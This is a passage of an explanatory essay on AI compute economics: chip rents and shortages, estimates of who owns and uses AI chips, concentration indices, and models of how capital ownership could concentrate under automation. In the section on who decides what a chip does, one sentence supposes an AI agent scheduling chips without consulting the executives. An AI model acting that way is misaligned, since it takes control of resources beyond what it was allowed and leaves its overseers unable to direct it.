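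Electricity is a small part of these prices. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so with cooling it uses roughly one kilowatt-hour every hour. If that costs 10 cents, electricity makes up 5 per cent of a $2 hourly price. But electricity suppliers could still have a lot of bargaining power, because a chip earns nothing without electricity. In a shortage, the chip's owner would rather pay 50 cents than leave it idle, and the extra 40 cents would be rent for whoever controlled the supply. Similarly, land is plentiful, but a data centre needs a site with a grid connection and permission to build, and a shortage of such sites would make their owners rich even if land in general stayed cheap.

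### Do chips lose value quickly?

Each new generation of chips does more computing for the money. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) estimates that the price of a given amount of computing speed falls by about 30 per cent a year, or 41 per cent for the less precise arithmetic that AI models can often use. At 30 per cent a year, computing power that costs $100 today would cost $17 in five years. If anyone could buy as many new chips as they wanted, owners of old chips could charge no more than the same work would cost on new ones, so rents on old chips should fall steeply.

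Rents for AI chips have risen this year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing increases since January of 35 per cent for the H100 and 160 per cent for the newer H200. Even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did at the start of the year. The firm invests in AI companies and might welcome such numbers, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* had already found a 40 per cent rise in the price of a one-year H100 rental.

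Both trends make sense if capacity is the binding limit, as in the model's second case. Customers can't get enough of the new chips, so the rent on an old one depends on what its work is worth to the next customer in line, and hardly at all on what a replacement would cost. This suggests that we can tell the shortage is over when old chips start to lose value about as fast as new ones improve.

Better algorithms also let each chip do more, which in the model's first case would destroy the rent. So far demand has grown too quickly for that to happen. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May, according to ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. Customers must now use about two and a half times as many tokens to spend the same amount. Kress said that the lower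 price had increased usage and pushed up rental prices for several generations of chips. Nvidia has an interest in reporting strong demand, but if rental prices rose while suppliers were adding chips, demand was probably growing faster than supply.

### Free models still need chips

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger threat to the companies that train models than to those that own compute. If a free model can match today's best one in a year, the developer of the best one can charge extra for it for about a year. But the free model still needs chips to run. SemiAnalysis lists soaring use of the open models GLM and Kimi K2.5 among the causes of the chip shortage.

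*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) takes the opposite view. It assumes that anyone can lease broadly similar chips, so competition will wear down the return on them and lasting rent will go to the owners of trained models and trusted brands. The paper acknowledges that this is an assumption about the future and that the leading developers currently run at a loss. In 2026 the money has mostly gone to the chip and memory makers.

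The assumption could still turn out to be right if chips became plentiful and open models stayed far enough behind the best ones for customers to keep paying for the difference. If chips became plentiful but free models were nearly as good as the best, neither chip owners nor developers could charge much above cost, and most of the benefit would go to customers.

### How long could a shortage last?

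New supply is slow to arrive. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre chip plant in Taiwan, which should start production in the first half of 2028, according to Zhang's *台积电法说会* (2026). In its third-quarter results, SK hynix predicted that the memory shortage would last through 2030. It also said on its earnings call that its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026).

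Sellers have good reason to predict a shortage. According to Tom's Hardware, Jason Chen, the chief executive of the computer maker Acer, claims that most major memory suppliers want to hype the shortage to protect their margins, and he expects prices to start falling by the second half of 2027. Chen has an interest too, because Acer buys memory. The head of Team Group, which makes memory products, does not expect supply to match demand before late 2028.

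Slow construction can also end in a glut, because plants ordered at the height of a boom may open after it is over. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the risk of overcapacity in memory. The boom could end sooner if the few companies that do most of the buying cut back. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong warns that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if funding costs or a slowdown in AI development made those buyers spend less.

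There is decent evidence for high compute rents over the next year or two, weaker evidence up to 2030, and very little after that. Under full automation, robots might build chip plants and power stations much faster than people do, but an economy run by machines would also need far more chips. Three companies make nearly all the memory, and they might build less than they could in order to keep prices high, just as the oasis owners in Trammell's desert would do better to stop digging.

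### Is "capital" too broad a category?

Some people who expect machines to replace workers doubt that capital in general will bring more power. They argue that when intelligence is cheap, value moves to whatever still limits production. A memory-chip plant could have earned its owner an 80 per cent margin in 2026, for example, while a barber's chair, which is also capital, could not. The division between labour and capital matters today because nearly every business needs workers. Once that need disappears, they expect the important divisions to be between owners of different kinds of capital, and some of today's powerful companies to lose out.

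A supermarket chain would suffer if wages collapsed, because it needs customers with money, but a company that sells chips to AI developers might not. Both now benefit from a growing economy, but they could end up wanting very different policies. The memory shortage has already produced a milder conflict of this kind between companies with plenty of capital. AI data centres have outbid the makers of ordinary computers for memory, and Engadget reports that Micron, one of the three big memory companies, has stopped selling directly to consumers and that PC shipments have fallen.

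*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that once machines do any work whose quality can be measured, the price of that work will fall towards the cost of compute and energy. It predicts that rent will then go to the owners of the physical resources that run the machines, and to those who can verify the results and insure customers against mistakes. A company with excellent software could therefore lose income to its insurer.

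Cheap intelligence could also remove some advantages of wealth. A rich litigant can now wear down a poor one by hiring more lawyers, but this would stop working if everyone had an excellent legal team for a few dollars.

These are good reasons not to treat capital as a single thing, but weaker reasons to expect power to spread, because owners can change their assets much more easily than workers can change their skills. A weaver whose trade disappears can't exchange her skills for a share in a power station, but the owner of the looms can sell them and buy one, provided she sells before everyone else sees that looms are obsolete. She may not even need to predict the next bottleneck if she holds shares at every level of the supply chain, because her gains on memory, for example, would offset her losses on chips.

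### Buying the next bottleneck

Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The latest increase came mainly from multi-year agreements to buy memory. The company is also providing $105 billion in credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio.

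Nvidia expects the memory shortage to reduce its gross margin from 74.8 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent in the following quarter, because it is absorbing higher component costs on orders it has already accepted. It then plans to charge customers more and expects to recover some of the lost margin. Although memory became a bottleneck and SK hynix's operating margin rose by 33 percentage points, the expected fall in Nvidia's gross margin is only about three points, largely because customers still had few alternatives to its chips.

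Buying early won't make the buyer rich if the seller also sees the shortage coming, because the price will include much of the future rent. The buyer will still get a secure supply, which can be valuable. Team Group's chief executive says his company can't get enough memory through its contracts, so it pays 30 to 50 per cent more on the open market. He warns that next year "even money can't buy goods" for some purchasers.

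Some chipmakers won't give buyers control over production. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip-making project called Terafab, which could reduce their dependence on suppliers. Zheng reports that TSMC is discussing a partnership with them but insists on operating any plant itself. Tesla and SpaceX might therefore pay for a factory and still depend on TSMC to run it.

An early buyer can also be wrong. Nvidia will owe its suppliers a great deal of money even if demand for AI falls, and an owner who invests heavily in power stations may find that the bottleneck was memory. Large owners can survive more of these mistakes because they can buy into several possible bottlenecks and need only one to pay off. A saver with $10,000 can spread her money just as widely through an index fund and earn the same percentage return, but SK hynix will not offer her a five-year contract, and no data centre needs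 her approval. When the bottleneck moves, power is therefore more likely to pass from one large owner to another than to small savers.

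## Who owns AI compute, and who uses it?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

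OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users of AI compute, but they rent almost all of it, so they barely appear in a list of owners.

### Counting other people's chips

Companies rarely say how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI has to infer the numbers. Most of the chips come from Nvidia, which discloses roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Analysts have estimated each customer's share of this revenue, putting Microsoft at about 21 per cent and Meta at about 11 per cent in 2024.

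The institute then compared these shares with the companies' spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 per cent in 2025, Nvidia's products would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI boom. The institute thought that unlikely, so it raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent.

Revenue still has to be converted into chips, and large customers get discounts. If hyperscalers buy half of all chips and pay 10 per cent less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys

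(1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1.06

times as many chips as the average price would suggest.

The estimates for other owners use different evidence. CoreWeave, the largest specialist AI cloud company, publishes its power capacity, which suggests that it owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The estimate for xAI, a developer now part of SpaceX, is about 550,000, based on the capacity of xAI's two big data centres in Memphis. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and the institute counts each company as the owner of the chips it designs.

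These estimates are very uncertain. Google's own chips, called TPUs, account for almost 4 million of its H100-equivalents, but the confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million, a range wider than Oracle's entire holding. Epoch AI (2026) also found in April 2026 that it had overstated the world total by about 5 per cent because it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category.

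The unit is also imperfect because it compares chips only by the maximum number of 8-bit operations they can perform per second. By this measure, a recent TPU counts as 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI warns that chips also differ in memory and software, and that the conversion works better for training models than for running them. Google's lead might be larger or smaller for some kinds of work.

"Ownership" here is looser than legal ownership. Epoch AI attributes chips to the company most associated with them, even if outside investors own part of the data centre or lenders hold the chips as collateral. Its estimates include chips that have been bought but not yet switched on, but leave out unsold stock and the relatively few chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

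The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, equal to about half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025.

Anthropic, rather than Google, may own some of the new TPUs. It has ordered $21 billion worth to own directly, and Broadcom has described a plan for one gigawatt of them in 2026. That would be roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents if each chip counts as 2.3 H100s. This is probably more than Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025.

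### What the renters use

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. About 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or closer to 12 million if it takes six.

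Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updates the estimates for these three developers and adds the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. The three used about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 22 per cent of the 16 million, and all five used about 6.1 million, or 38 per cent. If only 12 million were running, the five would have used just over half of them.

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses Nvidia's sales mix to convert this capacity into 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million. For Anthropic, the main figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error.

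Much of the remaining compute has little to do with chatbots. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, but in mid-2025 it used roughly half of its AI compute to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram and its other services. Google devotes about half of its AI compute to rentals and enterprise customers, and its laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares the other half with search and advertising. Smaller AI developers, video generators and biology models use some of the rest, though nobody has a full breakdown.

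### How concentrated is AI compute?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by squaring each participant's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, while ten equal owners score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same score.

With rounded holdings at the end of 2025, the index by owner looks like this:

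| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of chips sold | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| Everyone else | 4.3 | 21.5% | 0 to 91 |
| **Total** | **20** | **100%** | **about 1,270 to 1,360** |

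The last group adds almost nothing to the index if it consists of thousands of tiny owners, and about 91 if it consists of five companies the size of CoreWeave. Either way, ownership is about as concentrated as if seven or eight companies split all the chips equally.

The same calculation by user starts from the September estimates and assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation:

| User | H100-equivalents (millions, with 90% interval) | Share of chips in operation | Share squared |
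|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6.2% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 3.8% | 15 |
| Everyone else | 9.9 | 61.7% | 0 to 646 |
| **Total** | **16** | **100%** | **about 325 to 970** |

The upper figure is surely too high, because it assumes that every unlisted user is as large as OpenAI. Even so, the index by user is lower than the index by owner. It would still be lower if 12 million H100-equivalents were in operation, though only just at the upper end.

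The two measures differ because cloud companies divide large fleets of chips among many customers. If one company owned every chip in the world and rented them in equal shares to a hundred customers, the index would be 10,000 by owner and 100 by user. If ten cloud companies of equal size rented all their chips to a single developer, it would be 1,000 by owner and 10,000 by user. At the end of 2025 the world looked more like the first case, although OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

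Renting out compute can change the index by user without changing the index by owner. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If that deal had been in force at the end of 2025, the lower estimate of the index by user would have risen from about 325 to 345.

The result also depends on what counts as the market. Among the five laboratories alone, the index is about 2,200, which is about what it would be if four or five developers shared the compute equally. This figure is probably better for assessing the risk that one developer will pull far ahead of the rest, while the index by owner is more useful for assessing the risk that a few companies could shut everybody else out.

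Neither index measures how easily some users could get more compute. Google could decide internally to move chips from search or advertising to DeepMind, and Meta seems to have made a similar change late in 2025. OpenAI would have to find a company willing to rent it more. DeepMind and OpenAI may have used similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025, but Google owned about three times as much as either of them used.

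### Where the chips are

The seven companies in the owner table are all American, so American companies own at least 78 per cent of the world's AI compute. A somewhat smaller share is located in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The two estimates cover different periods, but a gap is plausible because American companies also build data centres abroad.

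China's share of AI compute is harder to estimate. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but that estimate leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls. The median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about a third of China's total compute, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures also leave out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI notes is generally legal under American rules. A chip that a Chinese developer rents from an American company in a third country therefore does not count towards China's share by ownership or by location.

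*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China a larger share, 15 per cent, and the United States about 75 per cent. But it measures the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, whereas the ownership figures are meant to cover all the leading AI chips. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the institute's data to compare countries, warns readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

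Most other countries have very little AI compute. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, cites University of Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI development, while more than 150 have none. American and Chinese companies operate over 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

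### How much do governments own?

Governments and universities used to own most of the largest AI machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that companies' share of these machines' total performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 per cent. The public sector's share could fall even if governments and universities kept all their machines and bought more, because companies bought far more.

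The public share of all AI chips is probably lower still. The ownership estimates leave about 16 per cent of the total to owners other than the seven American companies and the Chinese customers. Smaller cloud companies may own more than half of that. If so, governments and universities outside China own less than about 8 per cent of the world's AI compute. The public share inside China is unknown because the institute does not distinguish state owners from private ones there.

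In 2025, about 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects meant to make countries outside the United States more capable or independent in AI. Governments usually champion these projects, but companies own them, so the sales figures can make government ownership of compute look larger than it is. A government that announces a national AI data centre might still have to negotiate for computing time with the company that owns it.

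Public ownership of compute doesn't guarantee that the government decides how it is used. A government could own a national supercomputer and let companies choose most of the jobs it runs. It could also reserve part of a private data centre for its universities without owning any compute itself.

### Who decides what a chip does?

Even estimates of who uses compute do not measure who decides how it is used. Cloud companies run both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes this compute in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it and books the revenue, but excludes the equivalent compute from OpenAI's total, because Microsoft paid for it. Including or excluding it could change a developer's estimate by 10 to 25 per cent. The rule is sensible for accounting, but in both cases the developer may be unable to move the chips from serving customers to research.

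Customers also make some of the decisions, though calling them users of the compute greatly exaggerates their control over it. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to run models for around a billion people. A customer who asks for help with a tax return decides what a few chips work on for several seconds, within limits that OpenAI sets. She could not reserve those chips for cancer research next month, and if she stopped using the service, OpenAI would give the capacity to somebody else.

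At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The chips count as Oracle's in the ownership estimates and as OpenAI's in the usage estimates. Neither estimate shows what the chips are used for or who decides that, so both would stay the same if OpenAI's executives moved every chip from medical research to advertising, or if an AI agent began scheduling the chips without consulting them.

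## Would control of compute and capital keep concentrating?

Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, but ownership could become either more or less concentrated. An owner's share of all capital rises only while her capital grows faster than everyone else's, and she would have to sustain that faster growth for a long time to own nearly everything. Economists and AI researchers have suggested several reasons why somebody might manage this, some of which already apply and others of which depend on full automation.

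### How long does it take to pull ahead?

Suppose an owner starts with a share s of all capital. Her capital grows at a rate g each year, and everyone else's grows at h. After t years,

her capital ÷ everyone else's capital = [s/(1 − s)] × [(1 + g)/(1 + h)]^t

If she starts with 10 per cent, she has $1 for every $9 that other people have. If her capital then grows by 40 per cent a year and theirs by 30, the ratio of hers to theirs rises by about 7.7 per cent a year (1.4/1.3). Her capital equals everyone else's combined after about 30 years, and after another 30 she has $9 for every $1 of theirs. Both growth rates are extraordinary by past standards. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, calls growth of 30 per cent a year "explosive", and it is ten times the world's average since 1900.

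| Her growth per year | Everyone else's | Years to go from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 230 |
| 40% | 30% | 30 |
| 110% | 100% | 45 |
| 130% | 100% | 16 |

With a lead of ten percentage points, her share takes longer to reach a half in the third row than in the second, because the time depends on the ratio between the two growth factors. So fast growth doesn't concentrate capital by itself, but it does magnify the effect of differences in saving. If she reinvests all her income while everyone else reinvests three quarters, and capital earns 5 per cent, her share takes about 180 years to grow from a tenth to a half. If capital earns 40 per cent, the same saving rates produce the growth rates in the second row, and it takes 30 years.

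### Training costs that outgrow the market

Developers pay to train a model before it has any customers, and can then serve each customer cheaply. A developer with a hundred million users can therefore have a much lower training cost per user than one with a million. Korinek and Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that this favours large developers, as does the range of work a single model can do, from fixing computer code to planning holidays.

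Korinek and Vipra also report that spending on computing power for the leading systems has roughly tripled every year, which could leave room for fewer and fewer developers. Suppose customers provide $120 billion a year in profit before training costs, and a competitive model costs $10 billion a year to train. The market can support at most twelve developers. If training costs triple every year while profits only double, it can support eight the next year and one after six years, though extrapolating that far is unrealistic because training a model would then cost over $7 trillion a year. If profits triple too, there is still room for twelve. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether training costs or profits will grow faster.

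A second effect could widen an existing lead. AI models already do some of the programming for their successors, so the developer with the best model may also make the fastest progress on the next one. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. The loop lets the leader pull away only if progress doesn't become harder too quickly.

Neither effect needs full automation. High training costs matter now, and the feedback loop should get stronger as AI does more of the research.

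### Leaders that don't last

Technical leadership has changed hands often. When the first version of Korinek and Vipra's paper appeared in 2023, as *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. In a popular ranking based on users choosing between two models' answers, Anthropic briefly led in March 2024, Google took first place in August, and OpenAI later took it back. Users preferred the top model to the fourth-placed one only about 58 per cent of the time.

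Followers can catch up quickly partly because they can copy. They hire the leader's staff. Some also try to train their models on the output of the leading ones (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025, *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*). Prices also fell while these companies competed. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4 output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months.

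This is good evidence against the idea that today's leaders will lead forever, but weak evidence that capital is becoming less concentrated. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that the market is open to "someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". Very few people can spend that much, and if spending on leading models has kept tripling every year, doing the same in late 2026 costs about nine times as much as it did in late 2024.

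The big technology companies had also invested in many of the contenders. Microsoft and Nvidia both held stakes in OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection, while Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. A large Nvidia shareholder therefore had little reason to worry when the lead changed every few months. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that several competing models may also depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

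New cloud companies such as CoreWeave have also entered the market, but the five hyperscalers' combined share still rose from 63 to 71 per cent in the seven quarters to the end of 2025. By the formula above, the ratio of their compute to everyone else's grew by about 23 per cent a year. At that pace, their share would reach 90 per cent in a little over six years. However, seven quarters of uncertain estimates are a weak basis for a forecast, and the five also compete with one another.

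### Could antitrust stop it?

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. That July, American, British and European authorities issued a rare joint statement about competition in AI. Korinek and Vipra report that large technology companies had become wary of buying AI firms.

Companies have also absorbed rivals without buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million for a licence and hired its co-founders and most of its staff. Korinek and Vipra call this and similar deals by Amazon and Google "acquisitions-by-proxy". They want authorities to have stronger powers to act before a merger, because undoing it afterwards may be too late to recover business secrets.

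Even a strict competition authority would struggle to prevent concentration by other routes. Blocking mergers does little to slow a company that grows by building its own data centres. It does even less about a family that owns 5 per cent of every company in the world and reinvests the dividends, since the family's wealth could grow faster than everyone else's without a monopoly in any market.

### Saving more and earning more

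Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If nearly all income came from capital under full automation, the income figure would rise to at least the level for wealth.

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise further because the kinds of capital that poorer people own would do badly. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually a modest house, and automation would not particularly increase demand for such houses. Shares in companies should do better, but the richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, while the bottom half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might reach about 0.95. The highest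 on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Inequality would stay at that level if everyone paid the same tax rate, had no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel doubt that the last two conditions would hold. The rich have usually saved more than the poor, and if that continued under full automation, their share would keep growing as in Christiano's model. Large investors also tend to earn higher returns, because they can afford investment research that would not be worthwhile for a small saver. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the American universities with the largest endowments earned the highest returns on them.

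The gap in returns may be growing. In the United States, private firms held 8 per cent of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of assets like unpatented technology, which outsiders find hard to value and firms may not want to describe in public. Firms usually sell shares to the public to reach more investors, so if a few people owned nearly all wealth, firms would have little reason to sell shares to everyone else.

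Small savers have some access to private firms. Anyone with Microsoft shares indirectly owns a small part of OpenAI, and Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might make private firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool. They think this could narrow the gap between small and large investors but doubt it would close it. It seems very unlikely that small investors would ever earn more than large ones.

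The differences in saving and returns already exist, but capital's need for workers has so far limited their effects. Full automation would remove that limit.

### The Kelly rule

Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with the capital. Suppose an investment is equally likely to double or halve your money each year. Its average gain is 25 per cent a year. But if you keep everything you have in it, the typical result after a century is the amount you started with, because each halving cancels a doubling.

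Another investor keeps half her wealth in cash and half in the same investment, and restores the even split every year. She gains 50 per cent in good years and loses 25 per cent in bad ones, so one good year and one bad year together leave her 12.5 per cent richer. After a century she typically has about 360 times her original wealth.

Her strategy follows the Kelly rule, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel use the result that if everyone saves at the same rate and can choose from the same investments, the people who invest approximately by this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

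This may take a long time, however. After 30 years, the investor who keeps half in cash is typically about six times richer. If many people each put everything into a separate investment of this kind, about one in 6,000 would have at least 25 good years and become around a million times richer. The largest fortunes could belong to lucky gamblers for several generations. Trammell and Patel advise people who start far behind and want a noticeable share to take unusual risks, but warn that they will probably go bust.

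### Fortunes that people spend or divide

Many great fortunes have shrunk because an heir wasted the money or there were many heirs. Dividing a fortune would do much less to spread capital if growth were very fast. Suppose a family starts with 1 per cent of the world's capital, grows its wealth faster than everyone else for 30 years, and then splits it equally between two children. If the family's wealth grows at 5 per cent a year and everyone else's at 4, its share rises to 1.3 per cent and each child gets about 0.7, which is less than the parents started with. If the rates are 40 and 30 per cent, the family's share rises to 8.5 per cent and each child gets about 4.3. The parents would then need nine children to leave each of them with less than 1 per cent.

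Spending the money does more to reduce concentration, but mostly it moves wealth from one rich family to another. If machines build the yachts, the money spent on a yacht goes to whoever owns the machines. Trammell and Patel also expect that a spendthrift's descendants would be unable to recover the lost wealth. Today they can get jobs, save part of their wages and perhaps start a company. Fast-growing new firms take business from old ones and make their founders rich enough to rival the established rich. Under full automation, wages would be too small a part of income to rebuild a fortune, and the entrepreneurs would be machines that somebody already owned. A family that wasted 90 per cent of its wealth and then saved at the same rate as everyone else would stay at about a tenth of its former share of total wealth.

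Families would have a strong reason to prevent this, for instance by setting up trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital quickly. Charitable foundations' wealth could also grow faster than most people's. American law generally makes foundations spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, but one that earned 40 per cent and spent 5 per cent would still grow faster than owners whose wealth grew by 30 per cent.

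### Who should own the oven?

In the cases so far, a fortune grows through reinvestment. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) explains why people might agree to put their assets under central ownership even if everyone saves equally.

One of their examples is a chain of cafés. Suppose it has two managers and a headquarters. Each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes, and headquarters can invest in the whole business. No contract can specify this effort or investment in advance, so each party contributes only if it expects a share of the gain. That share depends on ownership, which determines what each party has left if they fall out. A manager can carry on alone if she owns her oven, but she leaves with nothing if the company owns it.

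The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each of the three parties the average of what it adds when they arrive in a random order. The managers can cooperate only through headquarters. The return on a manager's effort is therefore a weighted average, with a weight of 1/3 on the case where both others are already there, 1/6 on the case where only headquarters is, and 1/2 on the cases where she arrives first or finds only the other manager.

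Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of her effort when she works with headquarters, and let α be the fraction of the uncoordinated value that she could get alone with her own oven. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α

If she could get 40 per cent of the value on her own, coordination has to make her effort more than 2.2 times as valuable, but if she could get nothing on her own, any gain from coordination is enough. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the ovens, so central ownership can be better even when λ is somewhat below this threshold.

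But suppose only the manager knows that the school next door closes early on Wednesdays, along with a thousand similar things, and her oven is useless to anyone without this knowledge. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the oven, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that the manager should own it. This is a version of the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning, that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among many people and nobody can collect it in one place. If AI can extract what the manager knows from her sales records, headquarters can own that knowledge too, and the condition above applies again.

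Headquarters must also be able to use all this information. With N cafés, of which it can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.4, a headquarters needs a λ above 7 if it can follow 20 cafés, but only above 1.4 if it can follow all 100.

Central control of this kind began long before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked all its shops to head office by satellite and let central managers decide what each shop stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger. These figures are consistent with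 their theory but don't prove it, because other things also changed over those decades.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the most valuable knowledge is often held at headquarters. A franchise's cafés already get their instructions from a manual, but its marketing and supply chains depend on experts at head office. If AI gives a café owner the same expertise, she may not need the franchise. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at an innovation task as teams without it. He also expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did.

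His argument also points to a weakness in the model, which rules out cooperation between managers unless headquarters takes part. Independent cafés could use the same forecasting software and get many of the benefits of coordination. Goldfarb compares this to the millions of small sellers who use Amazon's marketplace or Shopify for payments and logistics while making their own business decisions. But each seller depends on a company that coordinates all of them and can raise its fees. Ownership of ovens might spread out while the power to set terms for their owners became more concentrated. Goldfarb accepts that his hopes depend on continued competition between AI developers.

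None of this requires full automation. The cafés could keep their human bakers, as long as AI was good at the managers' work. The managers also don't have to become poorer at first. In the model, everyone agrees on who owns what, so headquarters would presumably pay the managers for the ovens. They would then have money instead of control, and might eventually regret the exchange.

### A capital singularity

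Vincent and colleagues describe a more extreme outcome, a "capital singularity", in which financial, informational and market power all end up with a few actors or even one. They argue that competition pushes the price of any public information towards zero because copying it costs almost nothing. People who produce information have still earned something, partly thanks to copyright and partly because others find it hard to interpret, but Vincent and colleagues expect AI to weaken both protections.

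Suppose a geologist publishes a survey that reveals where to find lithium, but only to an expert who studies it for months. Today she can earn a living because few other people understand it. If AI can interpret the survey in minutes, everyone learns where the lithium is, and the profit goes to whoever can finance a mine first. Next time she may sell her survey privately to a mining company, or not make one. Vincent and colleagues think investors could conclude that the best way to profit from AI is to pool as much capital as possible and let a few people or AI agents decide how to use it. If larger pools earned higher returns, they would attract more capital and keep growing.

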